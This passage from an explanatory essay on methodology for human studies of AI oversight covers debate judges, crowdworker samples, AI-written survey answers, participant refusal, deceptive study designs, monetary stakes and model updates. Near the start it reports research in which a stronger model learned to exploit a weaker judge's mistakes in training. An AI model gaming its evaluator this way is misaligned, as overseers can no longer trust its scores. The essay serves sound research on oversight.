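Browser researchers could check their laboratory results against telemetry from millions of users. No comparable data exist for debate, because it isn't yet an established way to supervise AI systems at work. None of the four studies could compare its judges with overseers who rely on debates in their jobs.

Some recent research is closer to AI development but uses no human judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. With ordinary training, the stronger model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, while with debate the judge stayed reliable for longer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also treats debate mainly as a way to score answers for training rather than to help people decide. Such results can't replace those from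 human judges, because in Carro's experiments debate helped people but made several AI judges less accurate.

Courts are the closest existing practice to AI debate. In countries such as the United States and Britain, lawyers argue for opposing sides before a judge or jury. Michael and colleagues note that critics say this system favors the more skilled lawyer and the better-funded side. Two copies of the same AI model would be evenly matched, so these objections may not apply to AI debate. But court verdicts can't show how often debate leads to the wrong answer, because often nobody learns for certain whether a verdict was right.

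Researchers could partly test debate on questions whose answers become known later. At a software company, for example, two AI systems could debate whether a proposed change will break the product, and an engineer would decide whether to accept it. Other engineers, chosen at random, would get ordinary advice from one system or no advice. The company would then run every change, including rejected ones, on a test copy of the product to learn who had been right. The engineers would be doing their own work under their usual time pressure, and the adviser would be wrong as often as it is in normal use. However, the experiment would cover only questions that people can eventually check, and debate is meant to help with questions they can't.

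## Who takes part, what they are told and what they can lose

The judges of AI debates might have been more or less accurate with different training, instructions or pay. Researchers in every study of a safety feature also have to decide whom to recruit, what to tell them and what they can gain or lose.

### Whether crowdworkers resemble the public

Many security researchers recruit through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. In *How Well Do My Results Generalize?* (2019), Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek tested whether MTurk workers answer questions about security and privacy as other Americans do. They surveyed 480 MTurk workers and 428 members of a commercial web panel who were chosen to match the census on age, race, gender and income. They compared both groups' answers with those from a telephone survey of 3,000 randomly selected people. The telephone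 survey cost about $27 per person, the panel $3.50 and MTurk $1.

The MTurk workers resembled the public slightly more than the panel did, except among people who were 50 or older or had no more than a high school diploma. But their answers differed significantly from the telephone survey's on 14 of just over two dozen questions. Giving more weight to underrepresented groups only reduced that number to 11. Redmiles and colleagues suspected that the remaining differences came from internet skills rather than age or education. Weighting by age can't correct for this, because a 60-year-old who earns money on MTurk is probably more at ease online than most people her age.

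Three years later, Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *How Well Do My Results Generalize Now?*, could not reproduce the encouraging result for MTurk. They asked 30 questions of 800 MTurk workers and two groups of 800 people on Prolific, a platform built for research, and compared the answers with a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of 4,272 people. The last column of the table shows the average share of answers that would have to change for a group to match the Pew survey.

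| | Cost | Questions with significantly different answers | Average mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | $1,682 | 29 of 30 | 29% |
| MTurk, after filtering and weighting | – | 29 of 30 | 17% |
| Prolific, equal numbers of men and women | $1,600 | 21 of 30 | 14% |
| Prolific, matched to the census | $2,784 | 23 of 30 | 13% |

Matching the Prolific group to the census on age, sex and ethnicity added almost $1,200 to the cost and reduced the mismatch by one percentage point. On MTurk, asking people to define "digital privacy" in their own words was more useful, because 39% of workers there gave nonsense or copied text, compared with under 1% on Prolific.

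MTurk may not have declined as much as these studies suggest. Redmiles and colleagues had used only workers with "Master" status, which MTurk grants for good work, while Tang, Birrell and Lerner accepted anyone with at least 50 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate. The questions also differed, and the Pew survey was more than two years old by the time the online groups answered.

Prolific users matched the public well on opinions and past experiences but knew much more about security. On one factual question, 87% of the gender-balanced Prolific group answered correctly, compared with 63% of the public. A study on Prolific would probably overstate how many people understand a technical warning. It might also understate the advantage of a plain-language warning, because most participants could follow the technical version. Both comparisons used only surveys, so they don't show whether crowdworkers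 click on warnings as other people do.

### Answers written by AI

Some online participants have a chatbot write their answers, and estimates of how often this happens range from 1% to more than 80%. The highest estimate comes from a short survey about drones and privacy that Xu and Malkin ran in the summer of 2025 (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They recorded keystrokes and flagged people who both copied questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 41 of 49 people on MTurk and 4 of 50 on Prolific.

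Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm that the flagged people had used AI, and some who admitted it may have been clicking at random. Still, including the flagged answers would have distorted the results. These participants were more comfortable than others with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Only 67% of them answered a multiple-choice reading question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although chatbots answer it easily. Xu and Malkin think these participants may have used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. In a study of warnings, the careless clicking would distort the results more than the AI-written answers.

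Reducing AI use didn't necessarily improve the data. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on MTurk, suspected AI use fell to about 28%, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had better evidence about AI use on Prolific in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the 712,930 study submissions they had made there since December 2022. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. 21 people accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

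The true rate for these workers may be higher than 1%, because three-quarters of them also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. But people who use ChatGPT every week probably use it more than the average Prolific worker. The 1% is also an average over more than 127,000 studies, so a study with a lot of writing could have a much higher rate. The researchers who ran those studies paid for 99.6% of the affected submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly banned AI, so workers rarely lost pay for using it.

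AI agents can also complete whole surveys without a person. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests designed to detect agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, cites the company's own study of 5,200 participants on ten platforms, which found agents in at most 1% of responses outside MTurk.

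Prolific has a commercial interest in reporting a low figure, but other evidence supports it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video check that only 17% of agents could pass. Even if everyone who failed was an agent, agents could have made up only about 2.4% of the group, assuming they were no better at the check than the agents tested.

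Detection tests can also flag real people. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. With only 124 human surveys, the actual rate of false alarms could still be 2% or 3%. If such a checker flags 1% of a study's participants, everyone it flags may be human.

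### People who refuse to take part

A sample can also be misleading if certain people decline to take part. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. It began a second experiment that August with 57 programmers, who listed tasks they planned to do anyway. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

By the time METR ran its study, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it (METR, 2026). One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

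Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 2 hours each with AI and 20 without. AI would reduce her total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If she leaves those two tasks out of the study, it will find no saving.

METR's new results showed a time saving of 18% among the ten programmers from the first study and 4% among the others, but neither was clearly different from zero. METR believes the real saving was probably larger, but considers the data very weak evidence of its size.

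Studies of approval prompts could lose participants in the same way. Many Claude Code users avoid permission prompts. If a study requires people to answer every one, those who hate prompts may decline. The people who remain are probably more patient, so they may catch more dangerous commands than typical users would. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay to keep reluctant people in. Researchers could also report how many people declined and ask them why, which takes little effort.

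### Hiding the topic and hiding the study

In *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) describe experiments in which they and their coauthors hid from participants either the topic of the study or the fact that it was a study.

In the first study, 20 computer science students wrote user registration code for a university social network. The researchers told half of them to store passwords securely, which means scrambling them so that a thief who copies the database can't read them. They told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming tools are to use, and none of that group stored the passwords securely. The security instruction primed the students to think about security and also made it part of the job. Clients without a technical background seldom ask for security, so the version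 that hid the topic was closer to ordinary work.

Some students said they might have stored the passwords securely for a real company. The researchers therefore set up a front company and hired freelancers through Freelancer.com for what looked like a normal job, telling them only afterwards that it was a study. The freelancers handled passwords much as the students had. When the team repeated the experiment and openly advertised it as a study, the results did not differ significantly.

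This suggests that hiding the topic matters more than hiding the study, at least for this task. The deception may still have had some effect, but there is reason to expect only a small one, because in both versions the freelancers were doing a paid job for a stranger, and a password leak would have harmed the client's users rather than them. Learning that the job was a study changed little about what they could lose. A bank customer who learned the same thing would have more reason to relax.

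The researchers also ran the task as an announced online study with programmers employed by companies, who stored passwords more securely than the students and freelancers did. A study of students alone would have underestimated how well company programmers do. But the conditions ranked in the same order. All three groups did better when told to think about security, and both students and company programmers did better with a tool that had secure storage built in.

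### When deception is justified

The main objection to deception is that it takes away people's chance to refuse to take part in an experiment. The freelancers agreed only to a job. Someone in their position might turn down other work or hope for a second contract, and payment for the hours doesn't make up for that.

Researchers usually explain the deception afterwards. This debriefing can give people back some control, as when Karlof, Tygar and Wagner asked participants for consent again before using their data. But it can also be unpleasant. A programmer who learns that she approved a command to delete a customer database may feel foolish, or worry that her employer will find out.

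Deception can also harm people outside the study. Freelancers who have worked for a fake company may be more suspicious of the next real client. Participants may also distrust later studies, as Orne's students did, which damages the data of researchers who don't use deception.

The case for deception is that people sometimes behave differently when they know they are being tested. This can inflate the measured catch rate, and a company that relies on an inflated rate exposes its users to a danger they never agreed to. Researchers can also limit the harm that deception does to participants, as Schechter and colleagues did by never making them feel safer than they were. Many employers already send their staff fake phishing emails without saying when.

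The case for deceiving participants depends largely on whether an open study would give a different result, which researchers can test. The freelancer experiments did this, and their results will make it harder for the next team studying password storage to justify using a front company. Deception can also require extra design work and negotiations with ethics boards, according to Naiakshina and colleagues.

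A middle course is to ask people to consent to an unspecified test. A software company could ask its programmers to let researchers show them a harmless imitation of a dangerous request at some point in the next six months. The programmers wouldn't know when it would come or what it would look like. They could refuse, and those who took part could withdraw their data afterwards. The company would see only the overall results.

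People would probably be more alert just after agreeing to take part. If the researchers chose each person's test date at random, they could compare early and late catch rates to see whether this alertness faded. They couldn't fully correct for the programmers who refused, and those programmers might be the ones least likely to read the request.

### Money as a substitute for risk

Researchers can't infect participants' computers to find out how carefully people read warnings. In *Do We Snooze If We Can't Lose?*, Busse, Wermke and colleagues (2019) tried putting a small bonus at risk instead.

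They first repeated part of an earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues without the bonus. MTurk workers clicked "Yes" on a series of pop-ups until one told them they could click "No" to finish early. In one design, "Yes" stayed locked until they had moved the cursor across the message. The table shows how many people clicked "No" at the first opportunity.

| Pop-ups seen beforehand | Original, plain | Original, swipe | Repeat, plain | Repeat, swipe |
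|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

The swipe design did better in every comparison, including when researchers repeated the study on the same platform years later. Fewer people noticed the message in the repeat, possibly because different people were now working on the platform.

In the main experiment, 1,236 workers used pop-ups to choose whether to open messages. They were told to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some had no bonus, while others earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly accepted, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted one from "Unknown". The share of wrong choices was 12 percentage points lower with the smaller payment than with no bonus (95% interval 7 to 18) and 14 points lower with the larger one (9 to 20). Doubling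 the pay had made no detectable difference in Lee and Bauer's study of bank pictures, perhaps because they didn't tie the money to each click.

Money clearly made people pay attention, but the amount that would match a real security risk is uncertain. Fifty cents is trivial compared with losing years of photographs, but Busse and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost all shoppers gave an online store their birth date and income to save one euro per DVD. If people value their data that little, a small bonus could make them more careful in a study than they are at home.

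The loss also differed from a real one. Participants saw the bonus disappear immediately, whereas malicious software may do its damage weeks later, when the user no longer remembers the warning. Participants could also earn the money back within minutes. They had only just received it from the researchers, who could not reasonably have taken participants' own money. The researchers later offered everyone the full amount, so participants had been deceived about the risk.

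Participants lost nothing by refusing a message, although a real user who turns back loses the page or program she wanted. Participants also knew exactly which signature to reject, so the experiment tested whether they were reading rather than whether they could judge a risk. The researchers excluded 60 people who had refused every message, because doing so didn't follow the instructions. A very cautious user might also refuse every message at home, so excluding these people may have made the group look more careless.

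Busse and colleagues suggest comparing how people behave with and without such bonuses to how they behave in real life. A browser maker could show one warning to several groups with different amounts at stake and see which group's click-through rate is closest to the rate in its telemetry for that warning. The same amount might not work for another warning, because people may fear a fake bank more than an expired certificate.

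### How quickly results go out of date

Even a study with the right participants, instructions and stakes describes only one AI system at one point in time. The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 saw this as a serious problem for their uplift trials.

AI companies often update their models without telling researchers. One expert noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at once, researchers can still compare their groups, but the result describes a mixture of two systems. If it reaches some participants before others, the comparison may be unfair. An update probably won't happen during a one-hour laboratory task, but it may during a trial that follows people at work for three months, so the more realistic study is at greater risk.

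Users' skill with AI changes over time too. One expert expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first but possibly much more after six months of practice. Another pointed out that researchers often measure how well people use a model now, when the safety question is how well they will use it a few years after its release. The comparison group also changes as companies build AI into search engines and other everyday tools.

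Researchers can rerun a standard test set on a new model without recruiting anyone, but they need new participants to repeat a study of people, such as Bean and colleagues' trial of medical advice.

The experts suggested several remedies:

- AI companies could keep a fixed, numbered version of a model available until a study ends.
- Researchers could measure participants' skill with AI, balance it between groups and train those who need it.
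- Research teams could share standard tasks and agree on which tools the comparison group may use, so that results from different years are easier to compare.
- They could try out a study on AI agents first to find badly designed tasks, though agents can't replace the human participants.

Keeping the model version fixed makes a study better controlled, but the model will still become obsolete. Training participants may help predict what people will be able to do in a few years, but it makes the results less representative of what untrained people do today.

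One expert's proposal could keep results more current. Companies often release new products in stages, so researchers could compare people who already have a feature with those still waiting for it. This takes little extra work, because the company would stage the release anyway, and it involves real users and the current model. The comparison is fair only if the order doesn't depend on who is most eager or most skilled. A company could use the same method for a new warning or approval prompt and repeat it with each major update. It would also have to publish the results, and the experts did not expect 3 of the 16 studies they discussed to ever be published.
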